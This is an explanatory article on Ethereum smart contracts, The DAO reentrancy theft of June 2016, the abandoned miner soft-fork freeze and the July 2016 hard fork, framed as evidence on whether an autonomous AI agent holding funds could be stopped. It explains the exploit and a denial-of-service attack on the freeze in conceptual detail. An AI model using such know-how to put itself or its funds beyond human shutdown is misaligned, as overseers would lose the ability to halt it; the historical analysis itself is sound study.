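# The DAO fork of 2016 and what it shows about stopping autonomous AI agents

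## How a smart contract runs, and what stopping one could mean

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger of accounts that thousands of computers keep in matching copies and extend in batches called blocks. It has run since July 2015. Besides balances, the ledger holds programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out according to the rules in their code. In July 2016, most of the people running Ethereum agreed to change the ledger to move money out of one such program, The DAO, which nobody had the power to switch off. A minority refused the change and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. People now cite the case in debates over whether anyone could stop an AI agent that holds its own money on this kind of network. Its relevance depends on how a contract runs and on which of several different things people mean by "stop".

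### From a user to a block

In the *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who conceived Ethereum, treats a ledger as a state plus a rule for changing it. The state lists who has what. The rule takes the state and one transaction and returns either a new state or an error, written as APPLY(S, TX) → S′ or ERROR. If Alice and Bob have $50 each and Alice sends Bob $20, the new state is $30 for Alice and $70 for Bob. If she tries to send $70 instead, the rule returns an error because she doesn't have enough. A bank applies such a rule on its own computer, but on a blockchain many computers apply it with nobody in charge, so they need a way to agree on which transactions happened and in what order.

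Ethereum has ordinary accounts and contract accounts. A person controls an ordinary account with a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. A contract account has no key, and only its code controls it. That code runs when a transaction or another contract calls it. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, compared the idea to a vending machine. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, turns his comparison into a sample program that sells cupcakes. The program starts with 100 cupcakes and charges one ether, Ethereum's currency, for each. Anyone may call its "purchase" function, but only the owner, the account that put the contract on the ledger, may call "refill".

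Suppose a customer wants two cupcakes. Her wallet software writes a transaction containing the contract's address, 2 ether, the function she wants and the number two, and signs it with her key. *Transactions*, another page of the documentation, describes the next steps. The transaction spreads across the network and waits in a pool with other pending transactions. A validator, a participant who has deposited ether for the right to add blocks, picks it from the pool, runs the contract's code and puts the transaction into a block. Until September 2022, miners did this job and earned the right to add blocks by doing computational work, so the events of 2016 involve miners.

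The other validators check the block producer's result by running every transaction in the block again, and they sign the block only if it is valid, as a Stanford University lecture explains. Participants with no deposit at stake can also check by running a full node, a computer that verifies each block for itself. Geth, the most widely used client (the software that does the checking), tests a block by executing its transactions locally, according to Geth's *Node architecture*. So when people asked Buterin which hardware a contract runs on, he answered "all nodes, now and in the future," that download and validate the block. Someone who joins in ten years and replays the ledger from its beginning will run the cupcake sale again.

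Every step of this work uses gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation, and the caller pays for it. In an example from Buterin's white paper, a sender offers 2,000 gas at 0.001 ether per unit, and the system takes 2 ether from her in advance. Her 170-byte transaction uses 850 gas, at 5 gas per byte, and running the code uses another 187. She gets back 0.963 ether for the remaining 963 gas, so she pays 1.037 ether in fees. Buterin chose these prices for illustration, and real ones are far lower. In the example in *Transactions*, a plain payment uses 21,000 gas and costs 0.0042 ether. Most of that fee now disappears from circulation and the validator keeps a small tip, whereas in 2016 the miner kept the whole fee.

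Gas exists to deter spam and endless loops. *Gas and fees* explains that if a call runs out of gas midway, the client undoes every change the call made but does not return the fee. Whoever starts an endless loop therefore spends only her own money. Because each caller pays for her own call, a contract has no hosting bill, so its author can't shut it down by ceasing to pay, as the author of a website can.

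### Why nobody holds the switch

Suppose the owner of the cupcake contract wants to stop selling cupcakes. An owner has only the powers she wrote into the code before putting it on the ledger. She cannot delete the program, and it has no function that halts sales, so she can only stop refilling it and wait for buyers to empty the stock. The sample also has no function for paying out ether, so she cannot collect the customer's 2 ether, which will stay in the contract for good.

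Programmers can write an off switch into a contract. The white paper describes a savings wallet that Alice shares with a bank, Bob. Each of them can withdraw 1% of the money a day, and together they can withdraw all of it. If Bob turns out to be a crook, Alice can use her key to shut off his withdrawals. Buterin also showed how to make an application changeable even though each contract's code is permanent. A contract can store the address of a second contract that holds the working code, and whoever has the right to change that address can replace the code. In his outline of a decentralized autonomous organization, a body whose members govern its money through a contract, a two-thirds majority of members had that right. The beginners' version of *Introduction to smart contracts* says that a contract's code "cannot be changed once created", which is true of any single piece of code but can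 mislead readers about an application built from several. The same page notes that anyone can read a contract's terms before sending it money. A reader who knows the programming language can find out whether there is a switch and who controls it.

Switching off one machine does very little, because all the others keep running. Even a fault in the most popular client need not bring the network down. In 2016 attackers found a way to make that client, Geth, perform a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients did not have the flaw, and according to *Client diversity* they kept Ethereum running while Geth's developers fixed it.

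Block producers have more power than owners of ordinary machines because they choose which transactions go into a block. *The Problem of Censorship* (Buterin, 2015) examines how much more, using as its main example Tendermint, a design in which validators vote on each block. Validators with less than a third of the positions can keep a transaction out of their own blocks, but this only delays it slightly, since it will go into the next block that someone else produces. A group with more than a third can block it altogether. For Bitcoin, Buterin imagined the five largest mining firms and data centers acting together.

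### The promise of unstoppable applications

Ethereum's builders advertised this resistance to interference from the start. Joseph Lubin, one of the founders, wrote in *What is Ethereum?* (2014) that "short of shutting down the Internet, its operations cannot be halted". He had in mind BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that also runs on thousands of independent machines. He added that developers would have virtually no hosting work to do. Buterin's white paper called contracts "autonomous agents" that always execute their code whenever they receive a message or transaction.

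In its early description of itself, the project went further and claimed that applications would run as programmed "without any possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or third party interference". The economist Dirk Niepelt preserved this text in a note headed *Ethereum*, and a repost on the blogging site Steemit has it under the heading *Build unstoppable applications*. An early guide, *What is Ethereum*, said the system made stored data "forever unchangeable".

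These statements combine two claims of very different strength. The design gives good reason to believe the first, that the network as a whole will keep running. But Buterin himself had reservations about the second, that nobody can interfere with a particular application. A year before the DAO affair, he wrote that no design could absolutely prevent block producers from censoring transactions if enough of them colluded. He worried that they might start with transactions almost everyone detests and later censor others. At best, he hoped to make censorship expensive, or to make it impossible to censor one thing without censoring nearly everything.

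### Rules that people choose to run

Block producers who censor transactions work within the existing rules. Those rules are in the client software, which people can rewrite. Changing the rules is called a fork. In *Soft forks are safer than hard forks*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd defines a soft fork as a change that adds rules, so some previously valid blocks become invalid, and a hard fork as one that removes rules, so some previously invalid blocks become valid.

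The size of Bitcoin's blocks gives an example of each. *Soft Forks, Governance, Culture* (Sztorc, 2023) lists the 1-megabyte block limit of September 2010 among the notable soft forks. If a miner produces a 1.5-megabyte block after the change, new software rejects it, although old software would accept it. But as long as most miners enforce the limit, their chain of small blocks grows fastest, and old software follows it because small blocks break none of the old rules. People who never upgraded stay on the same ledger as everyone else.

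Raising the limit has the opposite effect, and Sztorc classifies the 2015 campaign to raise it as an attempted hard fork. If it had succeeded, new software would have accepted the 1.5-megabyte block, while old software would have rejected it and every later block built on it, however long the new chain grew. Everyone then has to choose a version. If both versions keep enough users, there is a chain split, which leaves two ledgers with a shared past.

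A hard fork can change more than technical settings such as block size. Developers can write any change into the client software, including one that moves ether from one account to another without the owner's signature. Old versions of the software will reject the result, so whether the change is accepted depends on how many people install the new version.

That fact is awkward for the idea of immutability, the claim that nobody can alter the ledger's past or the code on it. Cryptography supports the claim up to a point. Each block contains a fingerprint computed from the contents of the block before, so a change to an old entry alters every later fingerprint, and any client will detect it. If one operator edits her own copy to give herself a million ether, the other nodes reject her version and she is isolated. If nine in ten operators install software that makes the same edit, the remaining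 operators are isolated instead. In both cases the cryptography exposes the change, but people decide which ledger to keep using.

The social layer is the developers, node operators, block producers, exchanges and users whose choice of software determines which rules are in force. According to *Nodes and clients*, part of Ethereum's own documentation, full nodes could carry out a "social recovery" by choosing to follow the honest chain if an attacker overcame the system's financial defenses. An ability to override the ledger in one kind of emergency is hard to confine to that kind. *Transactions* puts the cost of changing a finalized block at many billions of dollars, but that cost applies to an attacker who has to beat the rules. People who change the rules by agreement have to persuade enough of the others instead.

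How many people would have to cooperate to stop a smart contract depends partly on the software that Ethereum's nodes run. According to *Client diversity*, 41% of nodes ran Geth in October 2025 and 38% ran a rival client, Nethermind, so two teams of developers write the transaction rules that about four fifths of the nodes apply. Neither team can install an update on anyone else's machine, so an operator who dislikes a new version can keep the old one.

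### Four ways to stop a contract

*Halting the code* means that calls to the contract no longer run. It is like unplugging a vending machine, which leaves the coins in the box. Alice's power over Bob's withdrawals is a small halt, limited to one function. If the contract's author didn't write a function for halting it, only new rules in the clients could do so, and most of the network would have to adopt them.

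*Freezing the funds* leaves the program in place but keeps its money from moving. Banks do this when a court orders them to block an account. The balance still appears on the statement, but the holder cannot spend it. On a blockchain, the block producers would refuse any transaction that takes money out of the contract, either by private arrangement or through a soft fork. Buterin saw a problem with recognizing these transactions, because in general the only sure way to learn what a program will do is to run it. A censor would have to run each suspicious transaction to the end and then discard it, so opponents could try to overload the censor with transactions that need a lot of computation. Buterin doubted that this alone would defeat a censor, since checking even the largest transaction took perhaps a tenth of a second.

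*Taking the funds away* leaves a contract on the ledger with a balance of zero. It still runs when someone calls it and can still receive new money. The funds may leave through a function in the code, including one that a thief exploits, or through a hard fork that rewrites the balances.

*Cutting the contract off* from users and suppliers leaves its code working but blocks the calls or data it depends on. Contracts are more exposed to this than the word "unstoppable" suggests. A contract cannot send a transaction by itself, so it does nothing until someone calls it, and many users can only do that through a website, a wallet program or a company that runs a node for them. Nor can a contract look anything up outside the blockchain. The white paper's example of a hedging contract, which pays out according to the dollar price of ether, needs somebody such as the NASDAQ stock exchange to supply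 the price. If that supplier quits and the contract names no other, it cannot work out who should get what, even though every node would still run its code correctly. Closing a website has a weaker effect, since anyone able to write their own transaction can still reach the contract.

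## June 2016: the attack on The DAO and the failed attempt to freeze the money

The DAO grew out of a plan to fund the development of internet-connected door locks. Slock.it, a German company, wanted to let people rent out anything with a lock on it through Ethereum. Christoph Jentzsch, the company's chief technology officer, describes how the plan changed in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* (2016). He started with a simple crowdfunding contract. Slock.it then decided to let contributors vote on how it used the money. In the end it gave them control of the whole fund and became one of the companies that could apply to it for money. Slock.it published the code, several people put copies of it on Ethereum, and the community picked one at random to become The DAO.

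### A fund without an off switch

The contract sold its own tokens for ether for 27 days from 30 April 2016. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) reports that 100 tokens cost one ether for the first two weeks, after which the price rose in steps of 0.05 ether to 1.5 ether for the last three days. By 26 May the contract had taken in about 11.6 million ether, worth some $150 million, or roughly 15% of all ether. Later accounts give dollar values from $139 million (Shin, *'Will ETH Survive?'*) to "nearly $200 million" (Sirer, 2026, *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*). The price of ether was changing, so the amount in ether is a better guide. Shin puts it at 11.7 million just before the attack.

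A company that wanted money from the fund first had to get its address onto a whitelist. A group of volunteers called curators kept the list, and changing it required any five of their eleven keys. Token holders then voted for at least two weeks, with votes in proportion to their tokens. A proposal needed a simple majority and a minimum turnout of 20% to 53%, depending on how much money it asked for. The curators' main job was to keep a large bloc of holders from voting the whole fund to itself. Several well-known Ethereum developers, including Buterin, volunteered as curators.

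The curators' only power was to refuse to let money go to an address. They could not halt the contract or freeze its balance, and they had nothing like the key that let Alice shut off Bob's withdrawals in Buterin's savings wallet. Nobody could correct the code in place. The holders could vote to move the money into a new contract with better code, but they would have to wait at least two weeks, and the largest transfers needed a turnout of 53%. The project's website presented this as a strength. According to Gerard's *The DAO*, it promised an organization run "solely with the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code".

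The contract did not pay ether out to individuals directly, so holders who wanted their money back had to either sell their tokens on an exchange or use a procedure called a split. To split, a holder opened a special proposal that named a new curator, usually herself, and waited seven days. Nobody had to approve it. She and anyone else who had voted yes could then call a function named splitDAO, which moved their share of the ether into a new contract, a child DAO. The child ran the same code, so it began with its own 27-day creation period. She could propose to pay herself the money only after that period ended, on day 34.

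### A warning about the voting rules

On 27 May, as the sale was ending, Hacking Distributed, a blog run by the Cornell computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer, published *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016). The post was a shorter version of the paper by Mark, Zamfir and Sirer. Vlad Zamfir was one of the curators. The post listed seven concerns, most of them about rules that rewarded holders for voting against their real opinion or exposed them to pressure from others.

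One problem was that anyone who voted on a proposal could not split until voting ended. A holder who thought a proposal was bad could vote no and risk losing money if it passed, or leave at once and risk nothing. Opponents would therefore tend to leave or keep quiet, and a large investor could exploit this by voting yes at the last minute. One investor had put in 888,888 ether and held 7.7% of the votes. A small proposal could pass with 20% turnout, so just over 10% of all tokens could carry it, and this investor needed allies with only about 2.3% more. A second concern was "stalking", in which an attacker could follow a departing holder into her child DAO, acquire 53% of it, and block her from taking her money out until she paid a ransom.

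The authors asked the curators to stop whitelisting proposals until somebody repaired the contract. They did not want the holders to decide by vote, because the vote would have relied on the same flawed rules. In early June, ChristophM (2016) nevertheless proposed a moratorium to the holders in *Proposal #5*, a page on the project's wiki. The moratorium was to last until the holders moved to an improved contract, which they did not do before the attack.

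A moratorium might have allowed time for a rewrite, but on its own it would not have prevented the theft, because it concerned proposals to spend money and the thief used a split. The bug the thief exploited was also not among the seven concerns, although Sirer recalls that his colleague Andrew Miller had warned of that type of bug as early as August 2014.

### How the contract paid the same holder many times

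Sirer compares the bug to a cash machine that checks a customer's balance, hands over the money, and only then deducts it from the account. This is safe only if the customer cannot make a second withdrawal before the deduction. On Ethereum, a second withdrawal is possible because the recipient of a payment can be a contract, which can run its own code before the sender's code continues.

Take a small version of The DAO with 100 ether and 10,000 tokens, in which one holder has 1,000 tokens, worth 10 ether. When she calls splitDAO, the function does three things in this order:

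1. It works out her share, 1,000 × 100 / 10,000 = 10 ether, and sends it to the child DAO.
2. It pays her any reward due from the fund's past investments.
3. It sets her token balance to zero.

Suppose the holder is a contract whose code responds to any payment by calling splitDAO again. The first run sends 10 ether to the child DAO and then pays the reward. That payment triggers a second run, which sends another 10 ether because the holder's balance is still 1,000 tokens. A third run does the same. If the holder's code then stops calling splitDAO, the three runs finish one after another, and each sets the balance to zero. The child DAO now has 30 ether. The main contract has 70, but the other holders' tokens should be worth 90.

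Two details helped the attacker. The formula used totals that the contract had saved at the time of the first split, so the payments did not shrink as the fund emptied. The DAO also made the payment call even though it had made no investments and owed practically no rewards, and this call allowed the attacker's code to run.

Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, which would have kept the attacker from multiplying a holding more than about thirty times. The attacker got around this too by having the attacking contract transfer its tokens to a second account at the deepest call. The first account was then already empty when step 3 ran, and the second account could use the tokens to start the cycle again.

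Programmers already knew about this kind of bug. A blog post on 9 June had warned that it affected many contracts, and on 12 June, according to Gerard, Slock.it's Stephan Tual announced that no DAO funds were at risk. In *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, Daian (2016) found that The DAO's programmers had corrected the pattern in an update they had not yet deployed. Although each function looked safe when read on its own, the update would not have prevented the attack. It corrected the function that paid rewards but not splitDAO, and because the corrected function still made a payment call, an attacker could still have re-entered splitDAO from there.

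### Twenty-seven days

The attack began on 17 June. The attacker used split proposal number 59, titled "Lonely, so Lonely", whose seven-day period had ended. When somebody alerted Buterin in Shanghai that afternoon, he thought it was almost certainly nothing, Shin writes, until he saw that the contract's balance had dropped from 11.7 million ether to a little over 9 million. The attacker eventually moved about 3.6 million ether, just under a third of the fund. Soon after the attack began, *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) put the loss at more than 2 million ether, or $40 million. A day later, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) put it at over $60 million. The news also pushed the price of ether down from $21.50 to $15, at which the stolen ether was worth $54 million.

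The thief could not spend the stolen ether yet. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, pointed out that it had gone into a child DAO and would have to stay there for about 27 days. This waiting period was meant to give a new fund time to sell tokens, and it applied to the thief only because every child DAO ran the same code as its parent. If The DAO had paid out ether directly, as Mark, Zamfir and Sirer had recommended for the sake of honest investors, the thief might have sold it that same afternoon. The community's response over the next month depended on this accidental delay, which lasted until 14 July.

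The bug was still there, so anyone could copy the attack and take the remaining two thirds of the ether. Members of Slock.it and the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind Ethereum's development, decided to take the ether first the same way. These volunteers, who became known as the Robin Hood group, needed another split whose seven-day wait was over or about to end. Griff Green of Slock.it posted an emergency appeal for holders with an open split. On 21 June Alex van de Sande, an Ethereum developer and curator, tweeted that The DAO was "being securely drained". ForkLog (2016) reported that the group's main address already held about $89 million in ether, with a little over $4 million left in the original contract.

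The rescued money was safer than before but still at risk, because it too sat in child DAOs with a 27-day lock and the same bug. The attacker had deliberately voted for other people's splits, which gave him or her the right to enter the resulting child DAOs. Each side could follow the other from one child DAO into the next unless someone changed the rules from outside.

### A freeze by vote of the miners

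Buterin proposed such a change on the day of the attack. From block 1,760,000, miners would treat as invalid any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. They would recognize these contracts by a fingerprint of their shared code. He stressed that there would be no rollback, so the blocks already on the ledger would stay as they were. His plan was a soft fork, since it only added a restriction, and it would have frozen the money without taking it from anyone. Calls to the contracts that sent no ether out would still have worked. Buterin wanted the freeze to give people time to discuss what to do next, including how to return the holders' ether.

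Geth's developers released the code a week later as version 1.4.8, and the makers of a rival client, Parity, added a similar mechanism. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners would decide whether to use it. Every block has a gas limit, a ceiling on the computation it can contain, and each miner may set it slightly above or below that of the previous block. The limit then stood at 4.7 million. Miners who favored the freeze would start Geth with an option that lowered the limit a little in every block they produced, toward a target of 3,141,592. The freeze would take effect if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, expected around 30 June, and would lapse otherwise.

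Miners who did nothing were counted as voting against the freeze. Everyone running the new version of the software would obey the result, however they had voted. If the freeze passed, miners who kept the old version could still include forbidden transactions, but the majority would reject their blocks and they would lose the rewards. Other users had no vote, and they did not have to install anything because the freeze broke none of the old rules.

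The freeze would also have caught people who had split off for ordinary reasons, because their contracts had the same fingerprint as the attacker's. Szilágyi proposed to exempt them in a later release. Version 1.4.8 already exempted two addresses through which the developers hoped to recover the money and return it. One was the wallet named as curator of the attacker's child DAO. Little in the mechanism was specific to The DAO. A developer's note in go-ethereum, Geth's source code repository, describes it as a generic way to block contracts by fingerprint, if whoever wants the block can persuade the miners.

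Support for the freeze was strong at first. Ten days after the theft, most people expected it to pass. The DAO's investors would then have been able to recover 0.70 ether for each ether they had put in, and no one could have accessed the stolen ether.

### Why miners would have worked for nothing

On 28 June, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer warned on Hacking Distributed (2016) that the freeze would let anyone make miners do large amounts of computation without paying for it.

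Before the freeze, a miner collected a fee whether a transaction succeeded or failed. Under the freeze, a miner could also run a transaction, find at the end that it took ether out of a blocked contract, and have to discard it and lose the fee. In the soft-fork code, go-ethereum (Geth) ran the whole transaction and recorded every contract that sent ether, and only then compared those contracts with the blocked fingerprint.

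The miner could not keep the fee and cancel only the theft, because computers running the old software did not apply the freeze. They would have run the same transaction, found it valid, and calculated different balances from the miner's, so they would have rejected the whole block. The miner therefore had to include the transaction with all its effects or leave it out and earn no fee from it.

An attacker could exploit this by writing a program that performs a million pointless calculations and then tries to take money out of the stolen fund. A transaction that used 4 million gas, enough to fill a block, at a price of 0.00000002 ether per unit would normally cost the sender 0.08 ether. Under the freeze it would cost nothing, so the sender could offer ten or a hundred times the usual price, and miners would process it first because they favor the best-paying transactions. With enough of these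 transactions, the majority would spend its time on work it had to discard and produce mostly empty blocks. The minority would still produce full blocks, but the majority would reject any that contained a forbidden transaction. No more money would be stolen, but Ethereum would become extremely slow.

Miners have no reliable way to recognize such transactions before running them. A miner could search the code for the stolen fund's address, but a program can store the address in scrambled form and reconstruct it only while running. More thorough analysis can take longer than running the program would. No method works for every program, for the same reason that no general procedure can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem).

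Gerard goes a little too far in concluding from this that miners would have had to solve the halting problem for the freeze to work. Every Ethereum program stops when its gas runs out, so a miner can always find out what a transaction does by running it. But that takes as much computation as processing the transaction normally, and under the freeze nobody would have paid for it.

### Repairs that fell short

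Hess, Keefer and Sirer reviewed the suggested repairs. The first was to have ordinary nodes run each transaction before passing it on, so that bad ones never reached the miners. At the time these nodes checked only the format and the signature. They earned nothing, so some would have left the network if given the extra work. The check would also have been easy to fool, because a transaction can behave differently depending on the block it ends up in. An attacker could write a program that does nothing unusual up to block 1,900,000 and raids the fund after that, and send it out just before the change. Their biggest objection was that every node would have had to install the new software or risk being cut off, when the attraction of a soft fork is that nodes don't all have to upgrade.

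Another idea was a new transaction format in which senders would list every contract they were going to call. Miners could then have checked the list with little computation. But developers would have had to rewrite and test wallets, exchanges and clients within days, and the authors thought the result would add needless complexity to a young system.

Two easier measures would have helped somewhat. A lower gas limit per transaction would have reduced the work each bad transaction could cause, but it would have shut out legitimate contracts that need a lot of computation. Miners could also have refused everything from an address once it had sent a bad transaction. The attacker would then have had to spend gas on a new address each time, but not enough to end the problem. A careless version of this rule might also have banned legitimate contracts that somebody else had caused to call The DAO.

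The last option was to go ahead and tolerate the attacks. The authors considered this workable for a short time and thought attacks might be less likely if everyone expected them. They worried less about the thief than about people who could bet on a fall in the price of ether and then cause one, or who would attack for amusement.

The Ethereum Foundation accepted the diagnosis on the same day. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated both the likelihood and the severity of an attack as high and suggested that miners vote against the freeze until someone found a better solution. He added that there was no rush, since as far as anyone knew the thief could not withdraw anything before 14 July. Miners changed their votes within hours. On 29 June, Szilágyi removed the soft fork from Geth and prepared version 1.4.9 without it (go-ethereum change log, 2016). The freeze never took effect, and the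 community turned to a hard fork, which it carried out on 20 July.

### Can a majority of miners censor a contract?

A week later, Sirer argued in Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* that the flaw was general and had little to do with The DAO or how Geth's developers had written the freeze. Any group of miners that tried to exclude transactions because of what they do would have to run them first, without pay, and opponents could overload the group with work. Even a majority of miners, he wrote, could not impose a rule against dealing with a particular contract. He called this protection "fantastic" and added that Bitcoin lacks it.

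He made one large exception. Miners can still filter transactions by anything they can read without running them, such as the format or the sender's address. They can therefore block a person whose address they know, and a contract is protected only as long as people can reach it from new addresses and by routes that are hard to recognize.

Even within those limits, Sirer concluded that censorship was impossible when he had shown only that it can be burdensome. Buterin had doubted a year earlier that this defense would be enough. A determined majority could also combine the partial repairs by running a suspicious transaction once and then refusing everything else from that sender. Since a sender must hold enough ether to cover the gas she offers, the ban would strand that ether, and the attack would no longer be free. Or the majority could accept only plain payments and calls to contracts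 it had already examined. This would block many harmless transactions and make Ethereum far less useful, but a majority under enough pressure might accept that. The loss was too great for a freeze meant to rescue Ethereum's reputation.

Tim Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) describes how a cartel with 51% of the mining power could censor blacklisted addresses by discarding every block that touches one. Such attacks had been rare or nonexistent, and he could only speculate about why. Perhaps too many miners were loyal to Ethereum, or they feared for the value of their ether and their equipment, or they expected the community to punish them with a hard fork. He does not list unpaid computation among the possible reasons.

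A real test came in August 2022, when the US Treasury put sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that hide where ether comes from by mixing many people's deposits. The next month, validators replaced miners. Many validators took finished blocks from specialized builders, through intermediaries called relays, and several relays announced that they would refuse blocks with sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that these relays at first accounted for more than 80% of the blocks sold through relays. All of them let some sanctioned transactions through, but far fewer than the other relays did, and their filtering was largely reliable except on days when the Treasury changed its list.

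*SoK* (2022), a survey of the same market, looked at one of those days, 8 November 2022, when the Treasury added new addresses, including the contract for Tornado Cash's token. None of the four self-declared compliant relays updated its filter promptly, and all of them passed transactions involving the new addresses. Until then, Flashbots had been the only one of the four without a lapse.

These findings are hard to reconcile with part of Sirer's argument. He had written that an Ethereum miner could not say "I will refuse to mine transactions that interact with contract X". Companies that handled most of the blocks in this market announced almost exactly that policy and largely kept to it, undeterred by the threat of unpaid work. But they kept such transactions out of only the blocks they handled themselves. The soft fork would also have required miners to reject other people's blocks that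 contained them. The companies did not do this, so nobody tested whether a majority could have enforced a complete ban.

If four blocks in five exclude a transaction, it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute at one block every twelve seconds. As *SoK* concludes, the sanctions delayed transactions but did not keep them off the ledger. Tornado Cash still lost most of its users. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that activity fell sharply after August 2022 and did not recover when the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, although the contracts kept running throughout.

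*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) proposes a way to make such delays expensive. Builders would have to include waiting transactions if the block had room, so a censor could delay them only by filling the rest of the block with better-paying transactions at its own expense. Researchers are still studying the weakness that made the soft fork fail. *Position Paper* (2026) describes new ways to overload builders with transactions they must run before they can tell whether to include them.

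## July 2016: how the hard fork was decided and carried out

After Geth's developers withdrew the soft fork, the community had about three weeks to agree on an alternative. The attacker's child DAO would finish its creation period on 14 July. A proposal to spend its money then had to stay open for two weeks, and *Ethereum Executes Blockchain Hard Fork to Return DAO Funds* (2016), a CoinDesk news report, gives 27 July as the day the attacker could have withdrawn the ether. The attacker could also have started a new split, which took seven days, and moved the ether into another child DAO from about 21 July, so a fork that named the contracts to be emptied had to happen before then.

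Slock.it published a specification for such a fork, and on 15 July the Ethereum Foundation put it to the public. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and that there was no right answer. He was correct that no single body could decide, because client developers had to write the change, node operators had to install it, miners had to build blocks on the result, and exchanges had to accept the new ledger's ether as the real ether. Holders of ether controlled none of these steps, but they could vote, and the new ledger's ether would be worth little if they did not want it.

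The developers had more control than the other groups, though. They chose the date, the list of contracts and how to consult everyone else. They had also done much of the preparation by then. The contract that would receive the money went onto the ledger at block 1,883,496, around 14 July. This did not commit anyone to the fork, since anyone can add a contract to Ethereum and this one held nothing yet.

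### A vote on the default setting

Wilcke announced that Geth would let users support or reject the fork, and that a vote would decide only which option it used for people who did not choose. The developers would count the votes at block 1,894,000, which fell on 16 July, and release the software soon afterwards.

They used carbonvote, a website that gives each voter's address one vote per ether it holds. A voter sends a transaction containing no ether to either a "yes" or a "no" address, as ChuckSRQ explains in *CarbonVote* for a version adapted to Ethereum Classic. She keeps her ether and pays only for gas. The site also ignored addresses known to belong to exchanges (Buterin, *Notes on Blockchain Governance*, 2017), so an exchange could not vote with its customers' deposits. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists the method among ways to govern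 a blockchain.

Addresses holding 4,542,416 ether took part in the vote, with 3,964,516 ether (87%) in favor of the fork and 577,899 (13%) against. Turnout was 5.5% of the roughly 82.05 million ether that existed at the time. Buterin later gave it as 4.5%, perhaps because the number of votes was about 4.5 million. One address cast about a quarter of the votes, roughly a million ether. According to Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history written from the side that kept the old ledger, the vote took less than 12 hours from announcement to close, so people in half the world were asleep for it.

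Even without the single large voter, more than 80% of the votes would have been for the fork. The low turnout makes the result harder to interpret, because another 3.4 million ether on the "no" side, about 4% of the total supply, would have reversed it, and the holders of more than 77 million ether had not voted. Opponents objected on these grounds, and according to a later account on Ethereum's own website, most people had not known about the vote.

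### What a default does

Geth 1.4.10 followed the fork unless the operator started it with the option "--oppose-dao-fork". *Hard fork options enabled*, a summary an Ethereum user posted at the time, lists what the other programs did. Parity 1.2.2 also supported the fork by default, and operators who disagreed had to add the setting "homestead-dogmatic". MyEtherWallet, a website through which many people used Ethereum, moved its users to the new ledger without asking. Mist, the Foundation's wallet program, had no default and asked each user to choose a ledger at startup.

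Geth's new version switched the fork on by default, so operators who installed it as a routine update, without changing the setting, joined the fork without having expressed a view. If the default had been off, those same operators would have stayed on the old ledger. Operators who disliked the fork could update and set the option against it. Those who never updated stayed on the old ledger, because old software rejects a hard fork. For the soft fork in June, by contrast, Szilágyi's procedure had counted miners who did nothing as votes against it.

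Ethereum Classic and the fork's supporters agree that the default mattered because, if supporters had needed to add a setting, many miners and node operators would have ended up on the old ledger by accident, and a chain split would have been almost certain. According to *Genesis*, Mist's neutral question had little effect because few Mist users were miners or exchanges, and those businesses ran Geth. Bitcoinist reported that the default frustrated opponents because it amounted to a "yes" from everyone who took no position.

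The vote therefore had consequences, although it bound nobody. Buterin calls this a loosely coupled vote. Some blockchains have tightly coupled votes, in which the software carries out the result automatically and a dissatisfied minority has to organize its own fork to escape. After the carbonvote, people still had to download and run the new version. A minority could refuse by doing nothing, or by typing one extra command-line option.

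### Pools and exchanges wait for each other

Most miners work through pools, which combine many people's machines and share the rewards. A pool's operator decides which ledger all its machines extend. By 15 July several pools were polling their members, weighting votes by computing power. *The Hard Fork* (2016), which CoinDesk published two days before the fork, reported that turnout was low in these polls too. Dwarfpool had about a quarter of the network's mining power, and less than 7% of that power voted, with a majority in favor. At Ethermine 14% had voted, with a clear majority in favor. At Ethpool 23% had voted, with a slim majority against.

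When the polls closed, Ethermine's vote was 75% for the fork and Ethpool's was 65% against. Ethpool supported the fork anyway. Its operators explained that all the other major pools would follow it, and that they would not risk the pool's income by mining on a chain that would very probably be abandoned. They had reserved the right in their voting rules, before the earlier poll on the soft fork, to ignore the result if most of the network went the other way.

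Ethpool's vote is better evidence of its operators' reasoning than of its members' opinions. The "no" share rose sharply on the last day, and members of Ethereum's forum suspected that someone had brought in outside machines to swing the vote. One miner said he had rented out his equipment to a customer who paid about 50% more than ordinary mining earned. Whoever cast those votes, the operators accepted that "no" had won but went against the result, giving income as their reason.

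F2Pool, which also ran one of the large Bitcoin pools, opposed rushed or controversial hard forks on principle. It told CoinDesk, "We are not willing to deploy this hard fork unless we have to." According to *The Hard Fork*, it was still likely to go along.

The exchanges had announced that they would treat whichever chain the miners chose as Ethereum. Poloniex and Kraken, which together handled more than half of all ether trading, planned to suspend deposits and withdrawals around the fork. Kraken said that all ether on its platform would afterwards belong to the chain with the most miners, and that it would reopen withdrawals once it was clear which chain had won. Bitfinex would wait for the longest valid chain.

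But miners need exchanges, because they pay for electricity and equipment by selling the ether they earn. Sirer made this point the day before the fork in Hacking Distributed's *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016). He thought people overrated mining power, and that a chain without exchanges would be just a harmless test network. The exchanges were waiting for the miners, and the miners wanted to be on whichever chain the exchanges would accept, so each side had to guess what the other would do.

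### A game with two stable outcomes

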